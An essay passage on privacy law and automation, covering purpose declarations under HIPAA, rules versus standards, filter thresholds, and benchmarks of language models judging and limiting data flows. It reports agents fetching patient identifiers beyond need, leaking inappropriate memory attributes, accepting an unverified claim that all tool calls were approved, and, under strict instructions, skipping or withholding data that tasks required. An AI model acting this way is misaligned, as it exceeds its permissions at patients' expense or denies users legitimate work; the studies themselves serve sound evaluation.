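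A longer log can help. In this model, a doctor who cares only about treatment sends about one X-ray in ten, while one who cares only about profit sends them all. An auditor who saw 60 referrals from 100 patients would have good reason to investigate. But a doctor who wanted the money and sent only the unclear X-rays would produce the same log as an honest colleague. Tschantz and colleagues accept this because such a doctor still does the right thing, though for the wrong reason.

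That answer is fairly convincing for the referral, since the patient gets the right care, but less so for privacy, where much of the harm comes from what the recipient does later. Dr Osei might ask for Ana's result to treat her, to find candidates for a drug trial that pays him for each recruit, or both. The request and the clinic's reply would be identical in each case. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* later extended the three researchers' account from actions to the use of information, but an auditor at the clinic has no log of what Dr Osei does with the result.

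The method also requires a model of medical practice with realistic probabilities and rewards. For instance, someone has to judge whether a second opinion on a clear X-ray would improve the diagnosis, since the referral is not redundant if it would. The underlying idea of purpose seems sound. In a survey for *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, people's use of the word "purpose" matched the planning account much better than an older account, which says an action is for a purpose if it advances that purpose. For enforcement, though, the method is best at flagging suspicious cases for a person to examine.

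### Declarations of purpose

The law often deals with the problem by asking the requester to state the purpose. Before many disclosures, HIPAA requires the clinic to verify who is asking and to obtain any statement the disclosure depends on. The clinic may then rely on documents that meet the requirements "on their face", if that is reasonable under the circumstances.

In April 2024, HHS used this technique for reproductive health care. Its new rule prohibited covered entities from disclosing health information for an investigation into someone merely for seeking, obtaining, providing or facilitating lawful reproductive health care. A police request for a patient's records could look the same whether the officer was investigating an abortion or billing fraud. In certain situations, the rule therefore required anyone requesting information that might relate to reproductive health care to attest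 that they would not use or disclose it for a prohibited purpose, as Reed Smith's *Federal court vacates 2024 HIPAA reproductive health privacy rule* (2025) explains.

The clinic might also not know whether the care had been lawful, particularly if another provider had given it in another state. The rule addressed this by requiring the clinic to presume that another provider's care was lawful unless the clinic actually knew otherwise or the requester supplied facts that gave a substantial basis for thinking it was unlawful. A program can apply this presumption more easily than it can investigate another state's law, but a person would still have to assess any facts the requester supplied.

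The rule lasted about a year. Carmel Purl, a doctor who owns a Texas clinic, sued HHS, arguing that the rule impeded her duty to report child abuse. On 18 June 2025, in *Purl v. HHS*, a federal judge in Texas vacated most of the rule nationwide (Kreick and Tanabe, *HIPAA Reproductive Health Care Privacy Rule Vacated*, 2025). The judge held that HHS lacked clear authority to create special protections for reproductive health information and that the rule unlawfully restricted state public health laws (National Law Review, *Federal Court Strikes Down HIPAA Reproductive Health Care Privacy Rule*). Clinics no longer have to obtain the attestations, according to Coppersmith Brief's *Federal Judge Vacates HIPAA Reproductive Health Care Privacy Rule* (2025).

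These grounds concern the limits of HHS's power, not whether attestations work, and HIPAA still relies on declarations elsewhere. The government's online edition of the regulations still printed the vacated prohibition in July 2026, more than a year after the ruling. In August, eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* still made other permissions subject to that prohibition. A program that took its rules from that site would have blocked disclosures that HIPAA allowed.

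If the signature is genuine, a signed declaration proves who made a statement and when, but not that the statement is true or that the requester won't later use the records for something else. An investigator can use the declaration as evidence against a requester who lied, which may discourage some people from lying.

A declaration lets a program check a document instead of judging someone's intentions. If the clinic reasonably relies on the declaration, it can meet its own duty even when the requester has lied. A gate (a deterministic program that applies a written policy to labels and records) could therefore enforce much of what HIPAA requires of the clinic by checking declarations, but the patient would get less protection than the rule seems to offer.

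But the gate cannot determine whether reliance is reasonable just by checking for a signature. Suppose an officer had signed the 2024 attestation and enclosed a letter saying that the police were looking for women who had obtained abortions. The form would have been complete, but the clinic could not reasonably have relied on it. A classifier that reads text could have helped by flagging the contradiction for a member of staff.

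### Do language models take only what they need?

An AI agent that works with medical records chooses what to look up and what to pass on. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested five language models on nine tasks, in 374,000 trials with 100 synthetic patients. Five of the tasks, such as judging how well a patient's diabetes was controlled, needed only clinical facts. The other four, such as looking up an insurance number, needed identifiers. Each model could call one tool that returned names, addresses and other identifiers, and two that returned clinical information without them.

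The identifiers were traceable fakes, so the researchers could check whether any appeared in the final answer. They also varied the privacy instructions and the wording of the request. The following rates exclude a condition that told the models to gather everything. Three models called the identifier tool in 10.5% to 24.4% of the trials that didn't need it, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.5% of trials without a privacy instruction and in none with one.

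When the user asked only for the clinical task, the three weaker models made unneeded tool calls in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. When the user also claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved all tool calls, the rate rose to between 43% and 76%. These models treated the claim as permission. A gate could have avoided this mistake by checking for a record of the approval.

Under the strictest instructions, between 48% and 93% of the three models' unneeded tool calls left no identifier in the final answer, so a content classifier that checked the answers would have missed those calls. HIPAA's standard covers use as well as disclosure, so a hospital that wants to limit what its agents look up needs a log of their tool calls. An unneeded call in this experiment is not necessarily a violation, however, because the experiment's test of each call is stricter than the law. As Lee and colleagues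 point out, HIPAA exempts treatment disclosures and works through role-based access.

When instructed to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the calls that its tasks required.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem without any pressure from the user. They gave ten agents 1,182 tasks and set a minimum scope that was enough to complete each one. In some tasks, an agent that needed two laboratory values could request those two fields or all the patient's fields. The agents obtained personal data outside the scope in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Agents that completed more tasks generally also took more data, but GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% and exceeded the scope in only 20.6%, so completing more tasks doesn't have to mean taking more data.

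Other experiments measure what information agents pass on. Fu and Fu (*ArguShield*, 2026) wrote 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and health care, in which an agent fills in a form for an outside service. They labelled each available piece of information as something to send, to send only if the user agrees, or to withhold. All four models completed every high-risk health care task, but their rates of unauthorised release were 60% to 80%.

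They then compared a privacy instruction with ArguShield, a program that checks each value before it leaves. ArguShield considers where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the value, asks the user or removes it. The averages for the everyday tasks in all three fields were:

| Protection | Unauthorised release | Tasks completed |
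|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction only | 4% | 75% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 97%, if the user approves every necessary request |

The instruction made the models withhold things the service needed. ArguShield avoided this partly by passing hard cases to the user, and the 97% figure depends on the user always agreeing when the task requires it. Real users might refuse by mistake or get into the habit of approving everything.

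Long-term memory makes it harder for an agent to share only what a task requires, because the agent has more information to choose from. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, gives a model a synthetic profile with about 100 personal attributes and labels each one as necessary or inappropriate for each task. For a loan application, for example, income is necessary and medical history is inappropriate. Leading models revealed up to 69% of the inappropriate attributes, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). Training can greatly reduce these leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had leaked about 26% of the inappropriate attributes at least once after 48 tasks, while a version trained to respect context stayed below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless material could weaken its ability to tell which information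 is appropriate to share, so an organisation should repeat such tests whenever it retrains a model.

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, argue that the memory system should control access, because an agent will use whatever helps it finish its task. In their experiments, policies on what an agent could recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but made the agent less helpful.

Lee and colleagues tested a comparable separation for medical records. They took 5,188 identifier-tool calls proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro and had a gate approve or refuse each one without seeing the identifiers. When DeepSeek judged its own calls, it approved 0.9% of the unneeded ones and refused 1.3% of the needed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 approved none of the unneeded calls and refused 0.6% of the needed ones. A fixed rule based only on the type of task made no mistakes.

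The rule was guaranteed a perfect score because it used the same labels the researchers used to grade the answers. The two models also had an advantage because their instructions contained the criterion behind those labels. The researchers set the labels themselves from clinical guidelines, and no clinicians reviewed them. A hospital that wanted similar results would first have to decide which of its tasks need a patient's identity. Real notes also often mix names with clinical facts, whereas the experiment kept them in separate tools.

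## Rules, standards and the cost of deciding in advance

A hospital that decides in advance which tasks need a patient's identity has written what legal theorists call a rule. The makers of a rule settle its content before anyone acts, so applying it mostly means establishing the facts. A standard, such as "reasonable efforts", gets its content when someone applies it to a case.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of legal rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who later judges what they did. HHS could easily write the standard "minimum necessary", but every clinic then has to work out what it means for each kind of request.

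The choice between a rule and a standard also affects behaviour. A clerk who can look up "for a billing query, send the visit note and the test date" will probably do that. A clerk who has to send "no more than the insurer needs" must guess or ask a lawyer. Kaplow concludes that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

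*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explains that how detailed a norm is and whether its content is settled in advance are separate matters. "Send at most five pages" is a simple rule. A protocol with a different list of entries for each of 40 types of claim is a complex rule, but its drafters have still settled its content in advance.

The choice between rules and standards also affects fairness, predictability and discretion, which Sullivan (1992) examines in *The Supreme Court, 1991 Term*. Suppose Ana Rivera and another patient make the same insurance claim. Under a fixed list, the insurer receives the same entries for both, whichever clerk is on duty, and the patients can find out beforehand what those entries are. Under the standard, a careful clerk could leave out a remark in Ana's visit note about her divorce, but a careless or prejudiced clerk would have just as much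 freedom. People who value fairness can therefore support either form, depending on whether they worry more about unequal treatment or about unusual cases.

In *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, Bernstein (2025) argues that the standards the US Supreme Court has created give judges so much discretion that the results are often inconsistent and unworkable, particularly in lower courts. Clerks have less legal training than judges, so a clinic that gives them only the words "minimum necessary" should expect similar problems.

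### How a threshold becomes a rule

Suppose the clinic buys a program that scores each draft reply to an insurer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain more information than the insurer needs, and blocks any reply that scores 0.7 or above. The law still requires the minimum necessary, but in practice the clinic's replies must now score below 0.7. Someone chose that threshold before the replies were written, so it is a rule by Kaplow's definition, even though a clerk couldn't tell from it what to send.

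Letting staff override the program doesn't necessarily turn it back into a standard. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), cites a US appeals court that found a federal agency's policy statement was in fact a rule. The agency had followed the statement in about 292 of 300 cases. Similarly, if the clinic's staff overrule the filter only eight times in 300, the threshold decides nearly every case.

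A rule can produce mistakes even when the software works perfectly. Suppose a simpler program blocks any reply of more than five pages to an insurer's billing query. Of 1,000 replies, 100 are over the limit, and 60 of those contain only what the insurer needs. Of the 900 shorter replies, 30 include something unnecessary, such as a prescription for an antidepressant. The program makes 90 mistakes even if it never miscounts a page. The rule is over-inclusive in the 60 cases, where it blocks replies it has no reason to block, and under-inclusive in the 30 it misses.

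Better software can fix ordinary prediction errors, such as misreading a scan and counting four pages as seven, but it cannot reduce the 90 mistakes, which come from the rule itself. To reduce those, the clinic has to change the rule, perhaps by listing permitted entries instead of counting pages, or let a person make exceptions. The error floor described earlier came from facts that the filter did not have. Here, the relevant facts may be on the page, but the rule does not use them.

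Tests can miss such mistakes. The page-counting program scores 100% if engineers label the 1,000 replies by length, but 91% if a privacy lawyer labels them by what each insurer needed. Lee and colleagues' fixed rule for medical records got its perfect score on labels of the first kind. A clinic should therefore ask who labelled a supplier's test data and what question they were answering.

Staff also adapt to a known limit. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, compare what people learn when a state leaves its laws unenforced. People can tell fairly clearly how far they can break an unenforced rule without consequences, but this is less clear with a standard, and the uncertainty may lead them to comply anyway. If the clinic never checks replies of five pages or fewer, its clerks may soon learn that they can send anything within that limit.

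### When a rule pays for itself

In simplified form, Kaplow's comparison fits on one line. Let D be the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard, and let S be the average saving each time someone applies it. The rule pays when the number of cases, n, is large enough:

n > D / S

The saving, S, has to account for mistakes. It is the cost of deciding a case under the standard plus the average cost of mistakes under the standard, minus the same two costs under the rule.

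Suppose a hospital group would spend $500,000 more on a detailed protocol for billing queries, and a program to apply it, than on telling staff to use their judgement. The costs per query are as follows:

| | Standard | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the case | $32 | $2 |
| Mistakes, on average | $4 | $9 |
| Total | $36 | $11 |

The rule saves $25 per query overall, so it breaks even at $500,000 / $25, or 20,000 queries. Its mistakes cost more than twice as much as the standard's, but it saves $30 of staff time on each query.

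A hospital group with 200,000 billing queries a year would recover the drafting cost in about five weeks. A single clinic with 2,000 a year would need ten years, and insurers or HHS would probably have changed their requirements by then. The clinic could instead share the cost with others by using a supplier's protocol, since a hundred clinics of its size have 200,000 queries a year between them. Buying a ready-made filter is often sensible for this reason, but it lets one supplier decide how a hundred clinics filter their mail.

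Unusual requests from the police are at the other extreme. If the hospital group receives 40 a year, a rule would take 500 years to break even on the same figures. The real figures would probably be worse, because a wrong disclosure could lead to a patient's arrest and a wrong refusal could leave someone in danger. Suppose a lawyer's review costs $200 and mistakes under it average $100 per request, while a fixed rule costs $2 to apply but its mistakes average $400. The rule then loses $102 on every request, so a higher volume would only increase the loss. HIPAA is consistent with this result, since it lets organisations use protocols for routine disclosures but requires them to review others individually.

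An organisation can start with the standard and write a protocol later. Once staff have decided several hundred similar queries, they will have worked out many of the answers that the protocol needs. If this cuts the extra drafting cost to $100,000, the break-even point falls to 4,000 queries.

The result also depends on whose costs the formula includes. In the example, the hospital saves the staff time, but patients bear much of the cost of the mistakes. A hospital that ignored the cost of mistakes would calculate a saving of $30 per query and a break-even point of about 16,700, so it would adopt some rules that do more harm than good.

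### A separate command for every case

Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predict that technology will remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible situations. When someone faced a legal choice, a machine would send them the command for that situation. Casey and Niblett call these commands "micro-directives", which would be as clear as rules and as closely fitted to each case as standards.

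Traffic control roughly illustrates the difference. A yield sign lets the driver judge whether it is safe to go, while a stop sign requires every driver to stop even when the road is empty. A traffic light with sensors can adjust to traffic, but the driver sees only red or green. Similarly, a clerk in Ana's clinic who opened the insurer's query would see "Send the visit note and the test date. Leave out the result." If the same insurer later received a claim for a glucose meter, the clerk would see an instruction to include the result.

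Billing suits this idea because there are many queries and many of them are alike. But the command can fit the case only as well as the information behind it allows. If Ana has revoked an authorisation on a paper form and nobody has entered it into the system, the program could issue a precise, unqualified command to break the law.

The program also needs an exact goal. If its only goal were to minimise disclosure, it would send nothing, and if its only goal were to get claims paid, it might send the whole file. Someone has to state how long a delay in payment is worth accepting to keep an antidepressant prescription private. Ana might be willing to wait a month, but a patient short of money might not. HHS avoided this question by writing a standard, and better prediction cannot settle it because people disagree about the values involved.

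One way around the problem is to train the program to predict what experienced reviewers would decide. The clinic gets more consistent decisions without having to decide how much privacy is worth. However, the program will reproduce any mistakes that most reviewers share, and it will have few examples of rare requests. The law can also change after training. A program trained on decisions from early 2025 might still require the attestations for reproductive health records that a court abolished that June. If the program has replaced the reviewers, there will be no new decisions to retrain it on.

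Corrections may also be lopsided. Citron cites the US government's "No Fly" list. If a terrorist gets on a plane, officials may study and fix the matching program, but if the program flags a four-year-old child, they probably won't investigate whether it flags too many people. She concludes that correcting only one type of error tends to build bias into the system. In the clinic, an insurer that receives too little information will ask for more, but a patient whose insurer receives too much usually won't find out. A program that learned from complaints would therefore gradually send insurers more information.

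Despite these objections, the proposal could work for some kinds of cases. A clinic could use case-specific commands for common queries where its records are complete and people broadly agree on the answer. But the claim that the trade-off between rules and standards will disappear seems wrong for privacy law. Someone would still have to collect facts about context and settle disagreements about values, and easier prediction does little to help with either task.

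### Reasons and appeals

A command could be correct and still objectionable because nobody can explain it. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, reply to Casey and Niblett that the end of rules and standards would also be the end of law. They define management as controlling affairs through particular directions, and argue that government by micro-directive would be management in this sense.

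Endicott and Yeung accept that general rules are partly arbitrary. Any rule is over- and under-inclusive, and its line could often have been drawn just as well elsewhere. But they argue that officials who apply a general rule can cite it as a reason for what they did, so the decision doesn't rest on their mere say-so. If the only ground for a decision is a pattern that a machine found in data, the people it affects cannot understand it as something the state has reasoned out and taken responsibility for. Endicott and Yeung would still allow the technology in areas of government that don't need general rules or human decisions.

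Their argument is about states, so it has limited force inside a clinic. A clinic already manages its clerks by telling them which pages to send, and nobody thinks this threatens the rule of law. The objection would be much stronger if HHS fined the clinic for departing from a command that neither HHS nor the clinic could explain.

Citron is concerned with procedure. American due process requires the government to give people notice of a decision against them and a chance to be heard, and she describes how automated welfare systems undermine both. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and law behind each of the computer's small decisions, so a person who wanted to appeal had little to examine. Officials who hear appeals also tend to presume that the computer is right.

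An expert could challenge that presumption by explaining the program's reasoning, but courts would probably find the expert too expensive. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the cost of an extra procedure against its benefits. Citron argues that they get this calculation wrong for software if they consider one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to find a fault that costs each affected person $20. In one person's appeal, the fee far exceeds the $20 at stake. But if the fault affects 20,000 people a year, correcting it saves them $400,000 a year, and the corrected program costs almost nothing extra to run. As in the break-even formula, a fixed cost can be worth paying when enough cases share it.

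The constitutional duty binds government bodies, such as a state Medicaid agency, and generally not a private clinic. But HIPAA gives patients some procedural rights against private providers. For example, a clinic that refuses a patient's request for her own records must explain the basis for the refusal in writing. Telling her that a program scored her request 0.74 would hardly explain it. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, recommend similar protections for automated scoring in general. They argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people should get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that misclassify them.

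A fixed protocol does well on this test. If the clinic sends too much of Ana's file, she can compare what it sent with the list or argue that the list itself is wrong, but she can do neither if the clinic relied on an unexplained score.

### Applying a standard with a language model

Language models can apply a standard with little effort, without anyone first turning it into a list of rules. The clinic could give a model the insurer's query, Ana's file and the instruction "select no more than the insurer needs to decide this claim", and get a proposed extract within seconds. The model could also take account of details that no drafter would have foreseen, such as the remark about Ana's divorce.

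This partly answers an older objection to automating law. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argues that because code is meant to remove the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language, most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, just as attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed. A language model takes its instructions in ordinary language, so the clinic can leave a word like "needs" as open as it is in the law.

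Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that computing will favour standards for a related reason. The main drawback of a standard is that people cannot be sure how a court will apply it. As computers get better at searching the law and predicting decisions, this uncertainty shrinks, and lawmakers have less reason to prefer fixed rules. Casey and Niblett also expect prediction to improve, but they think standards will disappear.

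In the billing example, the protocol costs $11 per query. Suppose a language model applies the standard for $1 per query and its mistakes cost an average of $15 per query. The protocol then saves only $5 per query, and its break-even point rises from 20,000 queries to 100,000. If the model's mistakes average $8 per query, applying the standard costs $9 in total, and the protocol never breaks even. The price of running the model hardly affects either result, so the clinic needs to know how often the model is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

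Language models could also make rules cheaper, by drafting protocols and comparing them with past decisions. If the drafting cost and the saving per query fell by the same proportion, the break-even point would not change. Cheap language models therefore don't clearly favour standards over rules, though they make both more affordable for a small clinic.

A model may also leave less of the standard open than it appears to. Once the clinic has chosen the model's version, instructions and settings, these largely determine how it will respond to any query. In Kaplow's terms, much of the content is already settled, as it is with a rule. But nobody has written the answers down, so a clerk can't look them up and a lawyer can't check them in advance. The supplier may then release a new version that gives different answers, which would change the clinic's policy without anyone deciding to do so.

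A model can at least write a reason for each choice, for example that it left out the result because the insurer asked only whether the test took place. The stated reason may not describe how the model reached its answer, and some critics say the same of judges' opinions. It is still useful, because a member of staff can compare it with the query and the file. Ana could also use it in a complaint in ways she couldn't use a score.

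A language model seems most useful for requests that are too varied for a protocol but too frequent for a lawyer to read each one. For the most common billing queries, a written list is easier to check and explain. For an unusual police request, a model could summarise the file and point out problems, but one mistake could do so much harm that the model's low running cost matters little. A clinic that left all of HIPAA's individual review to a model would also take a legal risk.

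### Who sets the threshold

A threshold contains a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose a program's score is an accurate estimate of the probability that a flow is unlawful, and a miss is w times as bad as a false block. The best threshold, t, is then

t = 1 / (1 + w)

This is the general form of the 1/21 threshold in the example of the thousand messages. It can also be rearranged to give the weight that a threshold implies, w = (1 − t) / t. A threshold of 50% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and a threshold of 90% implies that a false block is nine times as bad as a miss.

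A clinic that installs a filter with a default of 90% and never changes it has adopted that last view, probably without knowing it. The supplier may have had good reasons for the default, such as customers' complaints about blocked messages. But patients whose information got through the filter would seldom have complained to the supplier, and may not have known about it.

HIPAA requires the covered entity to make reasonable efforts. A supplier that handles patient data as a business associate has its own duties, but they don't relieve the clinic of its duty. If HHS asked why the filter had let Ana's antidepressant prescription through to an insurer, the clinic's use of the default setting would be a weak defense.

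Citron found the same problem in government. Programmers routinely changed the substance of rules when they translated them into code, although they had neither the authority nor the expertise to make policy. Outside companies usually built the systems and kept the code secret, so the public couldn't see the changes. Citron also quotes a legal services worker who said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard and expensive to automate. A clinic could make a similar mistake by adopting a page limit because its software can count pages.

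Whoever is responsible for privacy at the clinic should therefore choose the threshold. That person needs to know the rates of misses and false blocks at several thresholds, measured on the clinic's own messages, and may want different thresholds for different recipients. The clinic should record the reasons for its choice and reconsider it whenever the supplier changes the model, because the same threshold may then produce different results.

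Citron argues that code which changes policy for large numbers of people amounts to a new rule, even if the programmers didn't intend the change. Agencies usually have to publish a new rule and invite comments before they adopt it. By that argument, a state Medicaid agency might have to invite public comments before moving its filter from 50% to 90%.

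## How well language models judge when told the context

The savings from letting a language model apply a legal standard depend on how often the model is wrong. Since 2024, researchers have measured error rates by giving models descriptions of information flows, including the recipient and the purpose, and comparing their verdicts with the law. A model's mistakes can come from its legal reasoning or from facts that even a detailed description leaves out.

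### From a description to a verdict

Most of these judges work in three steps. Suppose the description reads "Ana Rivera's employer asked her clinic for her blood test result. Ana signed a form, and the clinic sent the result." The model first extracts the five parameters of contextual integrity. Here, the employer is the recipient and Ana's signed form supplies the transmission principle. Designers often split the transmission principle into parts. *GoldCoin* splits it into the purpose, what the message replies to, who consented and what the sender believed.

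The second step is to find the relevant law, which is hard because a description might mention a surgeon while HIPAA refers to a "covered entity". *Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) links everyday words to HIPAA's terms using a map of 296 roles and 211 kinds of sensitive information. In one version of the method, a language model restates the case in legal vocabulary, and a search program ranks HIPAA's clauses by the words they share with the restatement, giving more weight to rare words. Clauses also refer to one another. For example, the clause that allows disclosure with an authorisation depends on a second clause that prohibits certain uses and a third that defines a valid authorisation.

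In the last step, the model compares the case with the clauses and answers "permitted", "prohibited" or, if the law doesn't cover the case, "not applicable". This avoids having to translate the law into logic first, but there is no way to prove that the model applied the law correctly.

Models handle the first step fairly well. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned the parameters into multiple-choice questions. On HIPAA cases, five models averaged 92% when the wrong options were far from the right one in meaning, and 67% when they were close. Finding the law was harder. The models in *GoldCoin* had to name the right HIPAA clause from memory, and the best one did so in 53% of cases.

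### Where the cases and labels come from

These three projects share several authors and the same 214 American court cases. *GoldCoin* searched the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard Law School's archive of published decisions, for cases about the HIPAA Privacy Rule. GPT-4 extracted the facts and the court's conclusion from each decision. Two people who had studied privacy law corrected the results and removed the court's reasoning from the facts. This left 107 cases, and *GoldCoin* added 107 privacy cases outside HIPAA.

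A court's conclusion is a better label than a researcher's opinion. But the facts in a judgment were established through litigation, so they probably include more than a clinic would know when it sends a fax.

The 107 HIPAA cases were too few for both training and testing a model, so the researchers had GPT-4 write training cases. GPT-4 wrote several short stories for each of 269 clauses that permit an information flow and 40 that forbid one. The researchers discarded any story that lacked a sender, a recipient or another key parameter, or that did not match its clause, and kept one story per clause. Training on these stories worked much better than training on the law itself. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, judged 56% of the real HIPAA cases correctly before training, 43% after learning to recite HIPAA's clauses, and 79% after training on the stories.

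PrivaCI-Bench added other laws, with labels of varying quality:

| Test | Cases | Source of the labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GoldCoin*, does HIPAA apply? | All 214 | Court decisions and human review | 99.5% (Llama 2 13B, 2023, after training) |
| *GoldCoin*, is the flow permitted? | The 107 HIPAA cases | Court decisions | 79.4% (Llama 2 7B, 2023, after training) |
| *Privacy Checklist*, both questions | All 214 | As above | 89.7% (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024) |
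| *PrivaCI-Bench*, HIPAA | All 214 | As above | 89.3% (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) |
| *PrivaCI-Bench*, GDPR | 2,462 prohibited, 675 permitted | Enforcement cases for the first group, company privacy policies for the second | 92.0% (GPT-4o-mini, July 2024) |
| *PrivaCI-Bench*, EU AI Act | 3,000 invented cases | An online compliance questionnaire | 78.2% (QwQ-32B, March 2025) |

The GDPR score is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always answered "prohibited" would score 78%. The prohibited cases come from enforcement records, and the permitted ones come from policies that companies wrote about themselves, which the researchers assumed were lawful. A model may also be able to tell the two apart by their style, without applying the GDPR.

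PrivaCI-Bench also includes 70 privacy cases from the American Civil Liberties Union, which involve many different laws. The best model scored 72% on these, while a judge that always answered "prohibited" would have scored about 84%.

### One question for each provision

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses incomplete descriptions. In its example, someone accepts ChatGPT's terms and conditions. Most LLM judges would treat this as valid consent, but if the person is a child under 13 in the EU, the GDPR requires a guardian's authorisation. The description doesn't mention the person's age, so the judge can't determine whether this requirement applies.

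ContextLens, which appeared in April 2026, never asks the model whether a flow is lawful. For the GDPR, it works like this:

1. The researchers sort the law's provisions into four levels. From highest to lowest, these are the scope of the law, special conditions (such as those for children and health data), common provisions (such as the lawful bases for processing) and general principles.
2. The model reads the case and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each provision.
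3. A fixed program combines the answers. A flow needs at least one lawful basis, and it must not breach any general principle. When two levels disagree, the higher one prevails.
4. If the program finds nothing that permits the flow, it returns "prohibited". It also lists the "not sure" answers as missing facts.

ContextLens's order of precedence follows a common legal maxim that a specific rule overrides a general one, so the GDPR's article on health data overrides its article on lawful bases. Some scholars argue instead that a flow of health data has to satisfy both articles. If they are right, ContextLens could permit a disclosure that has no lawful basis. A lawyer would need to check the order of precedence, as with the logical translation of HIPAA.

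For the EU AI Act, the model answers ten multiple-choice questions, and the program follows the answers through a flowchart to a verdict. The researchers tested the method on part of PrivaCI-Bench, with these accuracies:

| Model | AI Act, asked directly | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, asked directly | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 58.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
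| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 71.2% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 74.8% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.9% |

The AI Act gains are large, but the test favours the method. PrivaCI-Bench created these cases by choosing a path through the compliance questionnaire and having GPT-4o write a story to fit it. ContextLens asks questions from the same questionnaire and follows the same flowchart. The model therefore only has to recover the answers that went into the story, which may be why models of such different ability all score between 86% and 89%. The results show that a small model can fill in a legal questionnaire from a description, which is useful, but they do not show that the questionnaire gives the right legal answer for real cases.

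The GDPR results are a fairer test of the method, and on them the three newer models, which all reason at length before answering, got worse. The default in step 4 explains part of the decline. Gemini found neither a permission nor a violation in 31 of the 628 cases, and the program classified all of them as prohibited. But leaving those cases out raises Gemini's accuracy only from 83.1% to 85.1%, so most of its nine-point drop has another cause.

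One candidate is the way errors add up when a flow has to pass every test. Suppose a model wrongly reports a breach 3% of the time for each of seven principles, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a lawful flow passes all seven is

0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81

so the program would block 19% of lawful flows, even though the model is right 97% of the time on each question. A cautious model that looks harder for possible breaches would block more.

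One test case illustrates this caution. Microsoft updated its privacy policy and told its users by email and on its website, and the case is labelled "permitted". Gemini answered that the users had been informed but had not consented, that no legal obligation applied, and that it was unclear whether a contract made the processing necessary. The program returned "prohibited", which counted as an error. Li and colleagues concede that Gemini's answers may have been right, since the description gives no lawful basis.

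### How many facts are missing

Nearly every description had gaps. Gemini marked at least one provision "not sure" in all 628 GDPR cases, with an average of 7.5 of the 32 provisions. GPT-4o-mini did so in 99% of cases, with an average of 5.2. On the AI Act cases, the three models examined found gaps in 98% to 100%.

These figures probably overstate the problem. For the AI Act, ContextLens counts "none of the above" as a missing fact, but it is the correct answer when, for example, the question is whether another company has modified an AI system and nobody has. For the GDPR, some of the missing facts don't matter. Once a description establishes that a person validly consented, the flow has a lawful basis, whether or not it was also necessary for a contract.

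The three models also disagreed about what was missing. Their agreement on the GDPR cases was only 0.21 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two graduate students with legal training agreed completely with each model on a sample of 30 cases, but they were judging whether each model's list was plausible, and different lists can be plausible for the same case. A clinic could use such a list as questions to ask, but shouldn't assume it is complete.

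Some evidence suggests that missing facts cause mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini judged the GDPR's lawful bases, facts were missing in 69% of the cases it got wrong and 40% of those it got right. The difference was only five percentage points for Gemini, and for Llama, facts were missing slightly more often in the cases it got right.

### Twenty prohibited disclosures

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on the 214 court cases. This was a side experiment in a paper that mainly proposes a gate that takes such decisions away from the model. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (with and without extended thinking), Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Each model received the five parameters and the facts of the case, but not the relevant HIPAA clauses.

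GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, at 87.8%. But HIPAA prohibited only 20 of the 214 flows, and GPT-5.4-mini permitted 11 of them.

The high score is possible because the other classes are so much larger. HIPAA permits 87 of the flows and doesn't apply to 107, so half the test only asks the model to recognise that a case is about something else. A judge that never answered "prohibited" but got everything else right would score

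194 / 214 = 90.7%

which is better than any of the models in this test, although it would miss every unlawful disclosure.

Twenty cases are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. If they were a random sample, 11 misses would be consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. Even a 34% miss rate would be far too high for a clinic to let the model decide on its own.

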